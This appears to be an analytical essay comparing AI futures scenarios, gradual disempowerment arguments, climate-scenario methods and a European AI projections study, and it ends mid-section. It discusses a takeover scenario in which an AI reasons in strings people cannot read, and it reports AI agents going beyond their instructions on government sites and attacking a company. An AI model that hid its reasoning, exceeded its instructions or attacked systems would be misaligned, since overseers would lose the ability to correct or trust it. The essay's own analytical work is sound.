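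The failed attempt at a longer slowdown is a good example. It is easy to recommend a pause until alignment is solved, but a writer who has to describe each month of that pause must say what China is doing, who checks that it has stopped, and why the American President still supports the policy a year later. If the writer has no believable answer, the recommendation may have a serious gap. According to Lawfare, the team calls this kind of test "scenario scrutiny".

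Detail also makes disagreement more specific, because readers who find the story absurd can point to the step that fails. They might object that AI will be excellent at code but poor at choosing experiments, or that experiments will need so much computing power that more researchers, human or artificial, will make little difference. Different evidence would settle each objection. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for alternative scenarios and invited readers to branch off wherever the story first went wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the response was disappointing, with few high-quality alternatives despite the enormous attention.

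### Ten steps at 90 percent

The more a story specifies, the less likely it is to come true. Suppose a story needs ten steps, each with a probability of 90 percent. If the steps are independent, the probability of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With twenty such steps, it falls to 12 percent. A reader who finds every step likely may therefore accept a conclusion that is probably false.

However, the steps in the technical chain aren't independent. If AI masters programming early, that suggests AI progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than expected, so the later steps will probably come quickly too. For this reason, Lifland treats the date of full coding automation and the speed of later progress as strongly correlated.

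Correlation between the steps can make a large difference. In an invented example, there is an 80 percent chance that AI progress is easy, in which case each of the ten steps has a 99 percent chance of happening. If progress is hard, each has a 54 percent chance. Each step still has a 90 percent chance overall (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54), but the chance that all ten happen is about 72 percent, more than twice the earlier figure.

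This reply works much better for the technology than for the rest of the plot. Easy AI progress doesn't make Chinese spies more competent or an American employee more willing to leak a memo. And however strongly the steps are correlated, a story can't be more probable than its least likely step. Lifland recalls assigning a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals the AI develops, so the story as written can't be more likely than that.

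Many of the details could be wrong without affecting the outcome, though. In the story, Agent-3 stops reasoning in English and uses strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that an artificial language, or English with hidden meanings, could have the same effect on the plot. They accept that if AI keeps reasoning in English that reflects its real thinking, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more hopeful. The story depends on people losing the ability to follow the AI's reasoning, and the number strings are one example of how that could happen.

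Extinction is also an uncertain part of the story. Lifland told AXRP that he saw a less than 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. Many of the co-authors put the chance close to 50 percent when they wrote the story.

Lifland has another argument for including improbable events. Suppose every month brings a 3 percent chance of something extraordinary. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome for each month will never include an extraordinary event. Over five years, though, the chance of at least one is about 84 percent, so the uneventful story is itself unlikely. Including one or two surprises is more realistic, even though the real ones will almost certainly be different.

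On this view, a scenario is one sample from many possible futures, which is a good defence against the complaint that a particular event is unlikely. But a planner learns very little about the range of futures from one sample, and the two endings share a history, so they add less than two separate stories would. A government that prepared only for *AI 2027* would have no scenario in which the theft fails, or in which AI learns to program superbly and then takes ten years to become good at research.

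### Criticism and revision of the timelines

How early superintelligence arrives in the story depends largely on how the trend in time horizons continues. In the original timelines model, Lifland gave a 45 percent weight to steady exponential growth, 45 percent to accelerating growth, in which each doubling comes faster than the last, and 10 percent to slower growth. Accelerating growth matters most because it can take the horizon to infinity by a definite date, as in the OECD's fastest scenario. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each one takes a fraction *s* less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after *d*/*s* months. With a first doubling of four months, that takes 27 months if *s* is 15 percent and 80 months if *s* is 5 percent.

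Lifland argues that growth should be faster than exponential because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which steady doubling would never achieve. This is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends up, but it doesn't give a date. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland agreed that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and described choosing it mainly from intuitions about how much harder longer tasks are, with some weight on fitting past data. Lifland added that people also disagree wildly about how capable AI must be to automate coding.

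Peter Johnson and a critic who writes as titotal found problems in the original model. Lifland told AXRP that the team accepted some of titotal's technical criticisms and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such exercises have little value. Notes on the *AI 2027* page record some of the fixes. In July 2025, the team reported updates that pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by 1.5 years. In December, it replaced a graph because it had generated the curve incorrectly.

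That same month, the team released the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. Team members' own forecasts changed less. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to about 2030. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030. By early 2026, his median was 2032 for a slightly easier milestone and about 2035 for AGI. Both still considered 2028 or 2029 the most likely single year for AGI, and Kokotajlo gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

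The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. If 2027 is slightly more likely than 2028, which is slightly more likely than 2029, and so on for decades, then 2027 is the best single guess even though AGI will probably come later. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035 when they published. They first noted in a footnote that their medians were later than the story's date, then moved the point to the introduction in November 2025 because readers had misunderstood.

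### The story against the events of 2026

By December 2026, events had differed from the story in several ways. In the story, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, but by the start of 2026 the team saw several companies competing for the lead, so it gave OpenBrain closer rivals in the later variant.

The story also relies on much larger training runs than some leading companies needed. OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 40 times as many as Anthropic used for most of its 2026 Claude models.

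The speedup of AI research looks closer to the original story than to the revised model. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. If algorithms account for half of progress, doubling the total requires algorithms to advance about three times as fast, which is the speedup OpenBrain gets from Agent-2 in January 2027. The comparison is rough, since METR's baseline period already included some help from AI, and part of the later increase may have come from more computing power. Even so, it gives reason to doubt the assumption that pushed the team's dates back the most.

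AI 2027's date of March 2027 for a superhuman coder still looks too early. The scenario assumes that by then AI can complete software tasks that take people years, and do so with 80 percent reliability. METR's figure for November 2026 is 27 hours at 50 percent reliability. If that task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would not reach even one working year, about 2,000 hours, until autumn 2028.

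### When the characters read the story

Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the slowdown ending, a vice president wins the 2028 election after a popular treaty with China.

A forecast about governments can change what governments do. In AI 2027, the argument for racing is that China is only two months behind and that a pause could give it control of the future. Officials who read the scenario and believed this might rush their own AI programme, and Chinese officials might rush theirs in response. Other readers might be frightened by the ending and work on a treaty, or make AI models harder to steal. Kokotajlo and colleagues say emphatically that they aren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events don't happen, but they can't control which lesson readers take.

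This makes the forecast hard to score. Suppose American companies read about the theft of Agent-2, improve their security, and never lose a model. The prediction of a theft would be wrong, but it might have come true if the companies had not read it. The UK scenarios partly avoid this problem because they leave out new policy by the government that commissioned them, whereas the White House is one of the main characters in *AI 2027*.

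Sarma and colleagues say that models of rapid AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. They want independent teams to test these models as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested, and to compare their predictions with events as evidence comes in. The case for such testing is strong when a model's result depends as much on one uncertain parameter as the original timelines model's did. An investor who sees only the headline year can't tell that a small change in that parameter could move it by several years.

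The team's next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, describes what the team wants governments to do. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment. Change is still very fast, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 combined a prediction of how governments would behave with an optimistic assumption that alignment would be easy, whereas Plan A's optimistic assumption is about governments.

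## Gradual disempowerment scenarios and the missing response from society

In *AI 2027*, people lose control of the future within a few years, and the outcome depends on one committee's vote. Other writers describe a slower loss in which nobody makes a decisive mistake and no AI system stages a coup. Their accounts cover wages, culture, elections, policing and war, so they avoid the narrow scope that critics disliked in the OECD's plan. They can still be linear in another way if AI keeps changing society while society does nothing to redirect AI.

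### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, though it is less visible. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideologies need human believers to spread them. If AI can fill these roles at lower cost, the systems no longer have to keep people well off.

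In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere, and businesses produce for whoever has it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

Culture changes for similar reasons. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from each other, and AI can cheaply produce songs and stories for each listener or reader. The spread of harmful ideologies has had a natural limit, because a community ruined by an ideology can't keep spreading it. That limit disappears if AI systems spread the ideology instead.

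Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave like one funded by oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing them. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which restrains even dictators, but automated forces would weaken that restraint.

In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but lose their say in how the economy and government work. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction without any AI system planning it.

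*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived brings it down. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, fake evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A basic income has fallen short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

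### How the harms reinforce each other

Both accounts rely on positive feedback, in which the effects of a change make the change larger. (The word "positive" doesn't mean that the result is good.) Negative feedback works against a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. These are some of the positive loops:

| Account | Loop |
| --- | --- |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms expect automation, so they train fewer people and then need more automation |
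| Kulveit and colleagues | AI companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which increases their profits |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI-made culture enters the training data of later AI models, which produce more of it |
| Kasirzadeh | Citizens resist surveillance, so governments watch them more closely |
| Kasirzadeh | People with the resources to adapt to AI gain most from it and can then adapt further |
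| Kasirzadeh | Automated traders react to market movements and make them larger |

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one system may fail to correct another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports people with payments funded by taxes on AI. This solves the immediate problem of income, but it makes people more dependent on the government. The government also has less reason to listen to them, because it no longer needs their taxes.

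Simplified accounts can leave out these loops. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) bases a flowchart on a gradual disempowerment scenario in which AI capability leads to widespread use, use displaces workers, and displaced workers can't afford to live. The paper classifies this risk as non-linear, but the sequence is a chain of derived variables that starts with capability. Risk managers are left to intervene mostly near the end of the chain, by managing how society absorbs AI and meeting people's basic needs.

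### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both accounts remain technologically deterministic despite their breadth. In the strong form of determinism, technology dictates social change. The weak form accepts that society influences technology in return but still treats technical momentum as the main force, so an account can include many social feedback loops and still be weakly deterministic.

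Jedlička complains that all the feedback in the two accounts reinforces the risk. One check they leave out is reinterpretation, in which people respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour can bankrupt a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, the public may demand restrictions on AI if it blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused.

People also organise against new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and opponents of frontier AI development have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. People whose jobs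 depend on AI companies could form an opposing bloc, so the result might be open conflict instead of quiet disempowerment.

AI would probably spread unevenly. The European Union has stronger employment protection and social security than the US, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that one technology would produce the same loss of influence everywhere.

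The most original part of Jedlička's argument is that society may react to very advanced AI before it exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social behaviour caused by the expectation of such AI. If enough people expect to lose their jobs or their freedom, they may force a change in AI development while they still have both. A warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it.

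The historical examples are less encouraging than they first appear. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. Several of the proposed mechanisms could also either increase or reduce resistance to AI. Someone who feels controlled by AI may rebel, but someone who grows up with an AI companion may defend it. Jedlička shows convincingly that scenario analyses should include more branches, but not that the branches in which people keep control are likely. The paper also gives no systematic procedure for turning its mechanisms into scenarios.

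Leaving out these branches could affect policy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined one text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critics of its present harms. They argue that all three present AI's path as predetermined, and that this narrows the options policymakers consider. Their study analyses only the texts' arguments, so it can't show how much they influenced any government.

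### What the original papers say about resistance

Jedlička's claim that the feedback is exclusively positive is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it, and answer, "Not necessarily." They discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation, protests and revolution, and explain why AI might weaken each one. A union has less leverage when an employer can replace its members with AI, and a government with advanced surveillance may be able to stop a protest before it starts. Their appendix also describes a check on development, in which a cultural stigma against an industry could leave it unable to recruit talented people.

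They also propose countermeasures, including limits on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work, and faster democratic processes. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. But they believe intervention is still possible.

Kasirzadeh's paper gives resistance a smaller role. Its diagram of accumulating risk has a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and a note mentions the threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. In the 2040 story, however, public resistance doesn't improve anything. Nobody wins a strike or passes a law that works, people who know they may be watched censor themselves, and the protests after the blackout add to the chaos.

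A fairer objection is that both papers acknowledge resistance but neither develops a future in which it succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues omit such a future partly for considered reasons, which Jedlička doesn't fully answer. Kasirzadeh's omission is mostly a choice about which story to tell.

### Would people respond in time?

Kulveit and colleagues can reasonably reply that their theory explains why negative feedback would weaken. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protest works partly because governments need people's cooperation. AI reduces both needs. People's success in resisting earlier machines may therefore be a poor guide, since those machines still left employers and armies dependent on people.

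An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose harm from AI would grow by 20 percent a year without resistance, and that resistance can lower this rate by 30*h* percentage points, where *h* is the share of essential work that people still do. With full resistance, harm then grows by 20 − 30*h* percent a year. It shrinks by 10 percent a year when people do all the essential work, stays constant when they do two-thirds of it, and grows by 10 percent a year when they do one-third, despite their best efforts.

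The same movement could succeed or fail depending on when it starts. Jedlička has reason to expect an early start, because people can act on what they fear before it happens. But the milder kind of disempowerment might come with rapid growth and rising incomes that hide the loss of power, which gives Kulveit and colleagues reason to expect a late start. The Hollywood strike supports Jedlička a little, since the writers acted while studios still needed them, but it isn't evidence of what people would do if AI made them richer first.

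Even an early response might fail if it isn't widespread. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if some countries restrict AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. By the same reasoning, they argue that adoption could stay uneven for years, but competition would favour the countries that hand over the most to AI.

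That argument comes close to weak determinism, although competition drives the outcome more than technology does. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military competition can constrain the overall outcome even when everyone is free for a while to make less competitive choices. This can happen even if people aren't passive, as long as some competitor always goes ahead and the others can't stop it. That is an assumption about coordination, and it could be wrong.

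Another defence is that both papers set out to show that a catastrophe is possible. An engineer can describe how a dam could fail without describing every way a repair crew might save it. This defence works well for Kasirzadeh, who calls the 2040 story a thought experiment, but less well for Kulveit and colleagues, who claim that the risk is substantial, because the size of the risk depends on how likely society's response is to succeed. In either case, a ministry deciding which responses to fund needs a scenario in which some of them work.

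### OpenAI's pause

Institutions acted on AI development itself in the autumn of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the pause on 26 September, just after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

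A company stopping work because its systems misbehaved is negative feedback, and neither disempowerment account includes such an event. But the pause lasted eleven days. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for public models, an eleven-day halt lowers that length on any later date by about 7 percent. Even this assumes that every developer stopped and none made up the lost time, but OpenAI's competitors could keep working.

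OpenAI's releases also suggest that its pauses in training delayed development at most. It had paused some training earlier, after its agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Within weeks, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). According to its *Safety* news page, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, five weeks after training resumed following the September pause. These dates can't show what OpenAI would have released without the pauses, but they give no sign that it abandoned a line of development.

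The safeguards may slow progress more than the eleven lost days. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* suggests a lasting demand on computing power. If monitoring took a fifth of the computing power available for research, Tadepalli's formula for software progress would give a rate about 10 percent lower (0.8^0.45 is roughly 0.90). That slowdown would add more than a month of delay every year, whereas the eleven days are lost only once. Training without the internet could also affect which skills a model learns, though it is too early to tell.

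The rest of the episode fits the argument from competition fairly well. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had thought it unnecessary to pause its own most capable models as long as its safeguards held. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said its pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants all developers to prove their safeguards work before passing agreed limits on capability, but it hasn't said exactly where the first limit should be.

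A shared rule would be a much stronger check than a voluntary pause. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If a regulator enforced this, development could stop at any run. By August, American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. But President Trump said in September that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

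### The chip rule and Moonshot

The US government did act to slow Chinese developers. Chinese laboratories had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. On 19 November, a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

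*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

That would slow Moonshot's progress as well as delay its next model. If each release still brought the same improvement, the company would need two years to make the progress it used to make in one. But the estimate assumes a complete loss of access, and the government may grant some licences. Moonshot could also find other chips or get more out of those it has. The rule was about two weeks old at the start of December, so no release could yet show its effect.

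The rule counts against strong determinism, because a legal decision in Washington may halve the speed at which one of China's leading developers advances. It also supports Jedlička's expectation that AI will develop at different speeds under different governments. But it is hard to see the rule as society defending human influence against AI. It restrains one country's developers while American ones continue, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to compete in this way. The frontier could continue along the same path with fewer Chinese companies close to it.

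### More variables, but still one path

Both events show that a scenario author can't take AI development as given and ask only what it does to society, though neither shows that the frontier has changed course. Adding social variables isn't enough to fix this. Suppose an author derives the economy from capability *C* as *E* = *f*(*C*), culture from both, and the state from all three. The scenario has four variables, but *C* determines the other three, so it contains no more possible futures than a scenario with capability alone.

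Letting the state influence capability would answer the complaint that society never affects AI development, since progress might slow or even stop as governments reacted. But if the author also derives the government's reaction from capability, each starting point still leads to only one future. To get a second future from the same starting point, the author has to vary something that capability doesn't determine.

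The argument between Jedlička and Kulveit suggests two such variables, which are when people respond and whether the resulting rules bind all the leading developers. Starting each scenario from the same level of capability gives four futures:

| Public response | Rules bind | What the scenario would test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | One company or country | Whether competitors cancel out the restraint |
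| Early | All leading developers | Whether people can keep their influence by acting together |
| Late | One company or country | Whether the loss of influence continues as Kulveit and colleagues fear |
| Late | All leading developers | Whether people still have enough power to enforce the rules |

OpenAI's pause belongs in the first row. A government could compare that row with the second to judge how much effort to put into an international agreement. It can't learn this from the milder and harsher futures in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because those futures differ in how much people lose, not in what people do to prevent the loss.

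## Staged scoping carried further: climate pathways and the appliedAI study

The OECD's experts proposed settling a few capability scenarios first and adding context later, but the second round hasn't appeared. Climate researchers completed a similar staged plan, which took about ten years and only partly worked.

### Fixing the atmosphere first

In the earliest climate scenarios, modellers doubled or quadrupled the carbon dioxide in the air and looked at how the climate responded. These scenarios differed in one variable, much as the OECD's main set does. Later scenarios added population, economic growth and technology. By 1999 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had written storylines to go with the numbers.

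One group of climate researchers wrote social scenarios and calculated emissions, a second fed the emissions into climate models, and a third used the resulting climates to study crops, floods and health. Each group had to wait for the one before it. The discussion of climate change effects in the IPCC's 2007 report still relied partly on scenarios from 1992, according to Moss, Edmonds and colleagues in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (2010).

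Moss and colleagues describe a different order of work, which starts in the middle of the chain. Researchers first agreed on four pathways for radiative forcing, which is the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre. They released these representative concentration pathways (RCPs) in 2009. RCCAP's *Representative Concentration Pathways*, an online summary, gives these values:

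| Pathway | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Greenhouse gases, as parts per million of CO₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RCP2.6 | Peaks at about 3, then falls to 2.6 by 2100 | About 490 at the peak |
| RCP4.5 | Levels off at 4.5 | About 650 |
| RCP6 | Levels off at 6, after 2100 | About 850 |
| RCP8.5 | Reaches 8.5 by 2100 and is still rising | About 1,370 |

A standard approximation from physics connects the last two columns: *F* = 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀), where *F* is the forcing, *C* is the concentration and *C*₀ is the pre-industrial concentration, about 278 parts per million. The four concentrations give forcings of 3.0, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. The formula has no term for who emitted the gas or why, so a climate modeller can work on the 4.5 pathway without knowing whether the world that produced it is rich, crowded or at war.

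That let climate modellers start their slow computer runs immediately, while social scientists studied how the world might develop to reach each pathway. Unlike the OECD proposal, the climate plan first settled the quantity the two groups would exchange, so neither had to wait for the other.

Moss, Babiker and colleagues expected pattern scaling to further reduce the number of full model runs needed. This method assumes that local changes grow in proportion to global warming. For example, a region that warms one and a half times as fast as the world warms by 3°C when the world warms by 2°C. A team with a new social scenario could then estimate the local climate without running the full model again, although Moss and colleagues warned that the method needed more testing.

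### Five societies without climate policy

The social side came next. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, proposed a basic set of shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) that other researchers could extend and, if necessary, change. The final set has five:

| Pathway | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting to climate change |
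| --- | --- | --- |
| SSP1, Sustainability | Low | Low |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | High | High |
| SSP4, Inequality | Low | High |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low |

The pathways run for a century "in the absence of climate change or climate policies", as *A New Scenario Framework for Climate Change Research* puts it. No such world can exist, because warming will harm people and governments will respond to it. But leaving out both has the same purpose as the UK government's "policy off" rule, and it lets a researcher add a hotter climate as well as a policy.

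The two difficulties in the table result from social conditions, and each pathway combines many of them, including population, schooling, trade and income. Comparing SSP1 with SSP3 therefore shows the combined effect of these conditions, but not how much of it is due to schooling. RAND's table of AGI futures has a similar weakness, though the climate researchers left the final outcome, such as flood damage, for later studies to calculate.

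### One row and one column

A matrix with forcing levels as rows and societies as columns has 20 boxes. Suppose a planner wants to know how many people will be flooded each year in a river delta late this century. The numbers here are invented.

| Forcing | SSP1, Sustainability | SSP3, Regional rivalry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 2 million | 9 million |
| 6 | Not studied | 12 million |

The scenarios in the top row have the same climate but different societies. The extra 7 million people in SSP3 result from a more crowded delta and a government that can't afford good defences. In the right-hand column, only the forcing differs, so the extra 3 million are due to the hotter climate.

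The column comparison is complicated by climate policy, which may itself affect the delta. Without such policy, SSP3 would end the century above 6, so reaching either box requires emissions cuts, and reaching 4.5 requires deeper ones. One team may assume a tax on farming emissions, which raises food prices and leaves families with less money to move to higher ground. Another may assume that only power stations pay. Both would publish a result for SSP3 at 4.5, but the results would differ because of a policy assumption that the matrix doesn't record.

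Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) deal with this through shared climate policy assumptions in a companion paper with the same main title, *A new scenario framework for climate change research*. These assumptions cover a policy's goals, its instruments and the obstacles it meets. One assumption might be that all countries adopt the same carbon price at once, and another that poorer countries join twenty years late. Teams that choose the same assumption can compare their results directly. The policy assumptions add a third dimension to the matrix, so three of them would turn 20 boxes into 60.

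In *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014) suggest also using the matrix to classify existing scenarios that weren't written for it, so that an assessment can bring together studies that fall in the same box.

### Boxes that the models left empty

Six modelling teams then tried to fill the boxes. In Keywan Riahi and colleagues' 2017 overview, none of the models could bring SSP3 down to 2.6 W/m², because countries in that scenario cooperate too little and too late. Only SSP5 reached 8.5 W/m² without climate policy.

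A failed model run means that the model found no solution within its limits on, for example, how fast countries can replace power stations. It doesn't prove that a future is impossible. The original RCP8.5 assumed a large population, slow income growth and modest technical progress, but the later teams reached the same forcing only with the rich, fast-growing society of SSP5. As Moss and colleagues said, two very different worlds can have the same forcing. Which of them a model can produce depends on its assumptions.

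The gaps matter to anyone who reads along a row. At 8.5, the consistent set includes only a society that can adapt easily, so it never combines the worst climate with the people least able to cope with it. An aid agency that wants to study that case has to pair SSP3 with the hotter climate itself, even though the models don't support the pairing. At 2.6, the hostile society is missing, so ambitious climate policy seems always to come with a fairly cooperative world.

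### The argument over 8.5

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that it was misleading to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", as many studies had. The pathway would need about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and policies already in place pointed to much less warming. A paper that treated the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 as the benefit of climate policy would therefore overstate that benefit.

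Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched the pathway to within 1 percent, and thought it remained useful for planning to mid-century. Warming might also release carbon from soils and permafrost that the emissions figures leave out.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. A pathway can match emissions for fifteen years and still be a poor guide to 2100, because the pathways are close together at first and separate later. A very high pathway is useful as a stress test even if it is unlikely, but it was a mistake to treat it as a forecast. An engineer who designs a dam wants to know what would break it, and modellers can detect the effects of strong forcing more easily against natural variation in the weather.

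Staging probably made that mistake easier. For years, researchers had four climate pathways but no finished social scenarios to match. Readers still needed some idea of what kind of world the 8.5 pathway described, and the easiest one to imagine was a world where nothing changes. The climate researchers also gave the pathways no probabilities. Moss and colleagues had already said that a key issue was whether anyone could usefully assign them.

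The second stage took years to follow the first. The pathways for forcing came out in 2009, the main papers on the societies and policy assumptions in 2013 and 2014, and the full set of model results in 2017. The IPCC's report of 2013 and 2014 used only the first stage, and the IPCC's climate projections did not combine the two until 2021. The first stage was still usable when the second arrived because the atmosphere changes slowly. The concentration of carbon dioxide rose by about 5 percent between 2009 and 2017.

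### Three speeds for Europe

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, took a much quicker route for AI. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, dated March 2026, covers every stage in one document. It begins with three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in how fast capability improves. The institute calls them projections because it doesn't consider them full scenarios. The report then examines what drives that speed, estimates probabilities, works out the effects on ten areas of European life and recommends measures.

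The institute holds several things fixed in all three scenarios. New data centres take two to four years to build, so decisions already made will largely determine the supply of computing power until 2029. Europe will continue to depend on foreign chips, cloud services and models. Both are good examples of what Wack called predetermined elements. The institute also fixes the slowness of public bodies, whose larger computer purchases often take 12 to 24 months, and the competitive pressure on firms.

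| Projection | Probability | Labour market | Public finance | Health and care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | 5% | Moderate effect | Manageable | Positive |
| Continued Pace | 50% | High | Significant stress | Strongly positive, if governed |
| Accelerated | 45% | Severe | Potential crisis | Transformative, with governance |

Unlike the climate researchers, the institute gives probabilities, which should stop readers from mistaking an extreme case for the expected one. It chose them by judgement after looking at four drivers: new model designs, AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It considers the automation of AI research the most likely of these to decide between Continued Pace and Accelerated. It bases its 45 percent estimate partly on the fact that the heads of leading AI companies expect very powerful systems soon. That is weak evidence, because those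 companies are raising money on the same expectation. METR's later assessment of research at Anthropic is much stronger evidence.

The low figure for Plateau rests on the claim that all four drivers would have to stall together. But each driver could move at any of three speeds, which gives 81 combinations, and the projections cover three of them. Software could advance quickly while robots are held back by batteries, which the institute says improve by only 5 to 10 percent a year. One projection would then fit a law firm and another would fit a factory.

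### From probabilities to measures

The later stages use the probabilities in a simple way. The institute lists 20 "no-regret" measures that it wants under every projection, such as retraining programmes, and gives them a probability of 1. Eight more, including a European early-warning system, are for Continued Pace or Accelerated, so their probability is 50 + 45, or 95 percent. The remaining five, such as emergency plans for lost tax revenue, are mainly for Accelerated and get 45 percent. (The summary of the paper counts 19 and 12 measures where the full list has 20 and 13.)

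For 28 of the 33 measures, the probability is at least 95 percent, and it hardly matters whether progress continues or accelerates. The forecast affects only the other five. If the institute had assigned Plateau a probability of 30 percent, the eight measures in the middle group would have fallen to 70 percent or less, and a government short of money might have postponed some of them.

These figures are the chances that each projection comes true, not the chances that Europe will need the measure. Whether tax revenue collapses under Accelerated depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how governments tax them. If the chance of needing emergency taxes is 60 percent under Accelerated and 10 percent under Continued Pace, the overall chance is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 32 percent, which is lower than the 45 percent chance of Accelerated itself.

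The institute says that outcomes depend on how societies respond. Yet its tables give each projection only one labour market and one tax system, so in practice it derives them from the speed of capability progress. The health column includes the condition "if governed", but the tables don't vary governance within a projection. A health ministry would want to compare Continued Pace with and without good governance, along a single row. The paper has material for such a comparison, since it describes what could happen in each of the ten areas "if done right". For work, this is a week of 10 to 20 hours with no loss of living standards. But the institute doesn't attach these descriptions to a projection, so readers can't tell whether the short week needs accelerated progress or only better policy.

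### The revisions

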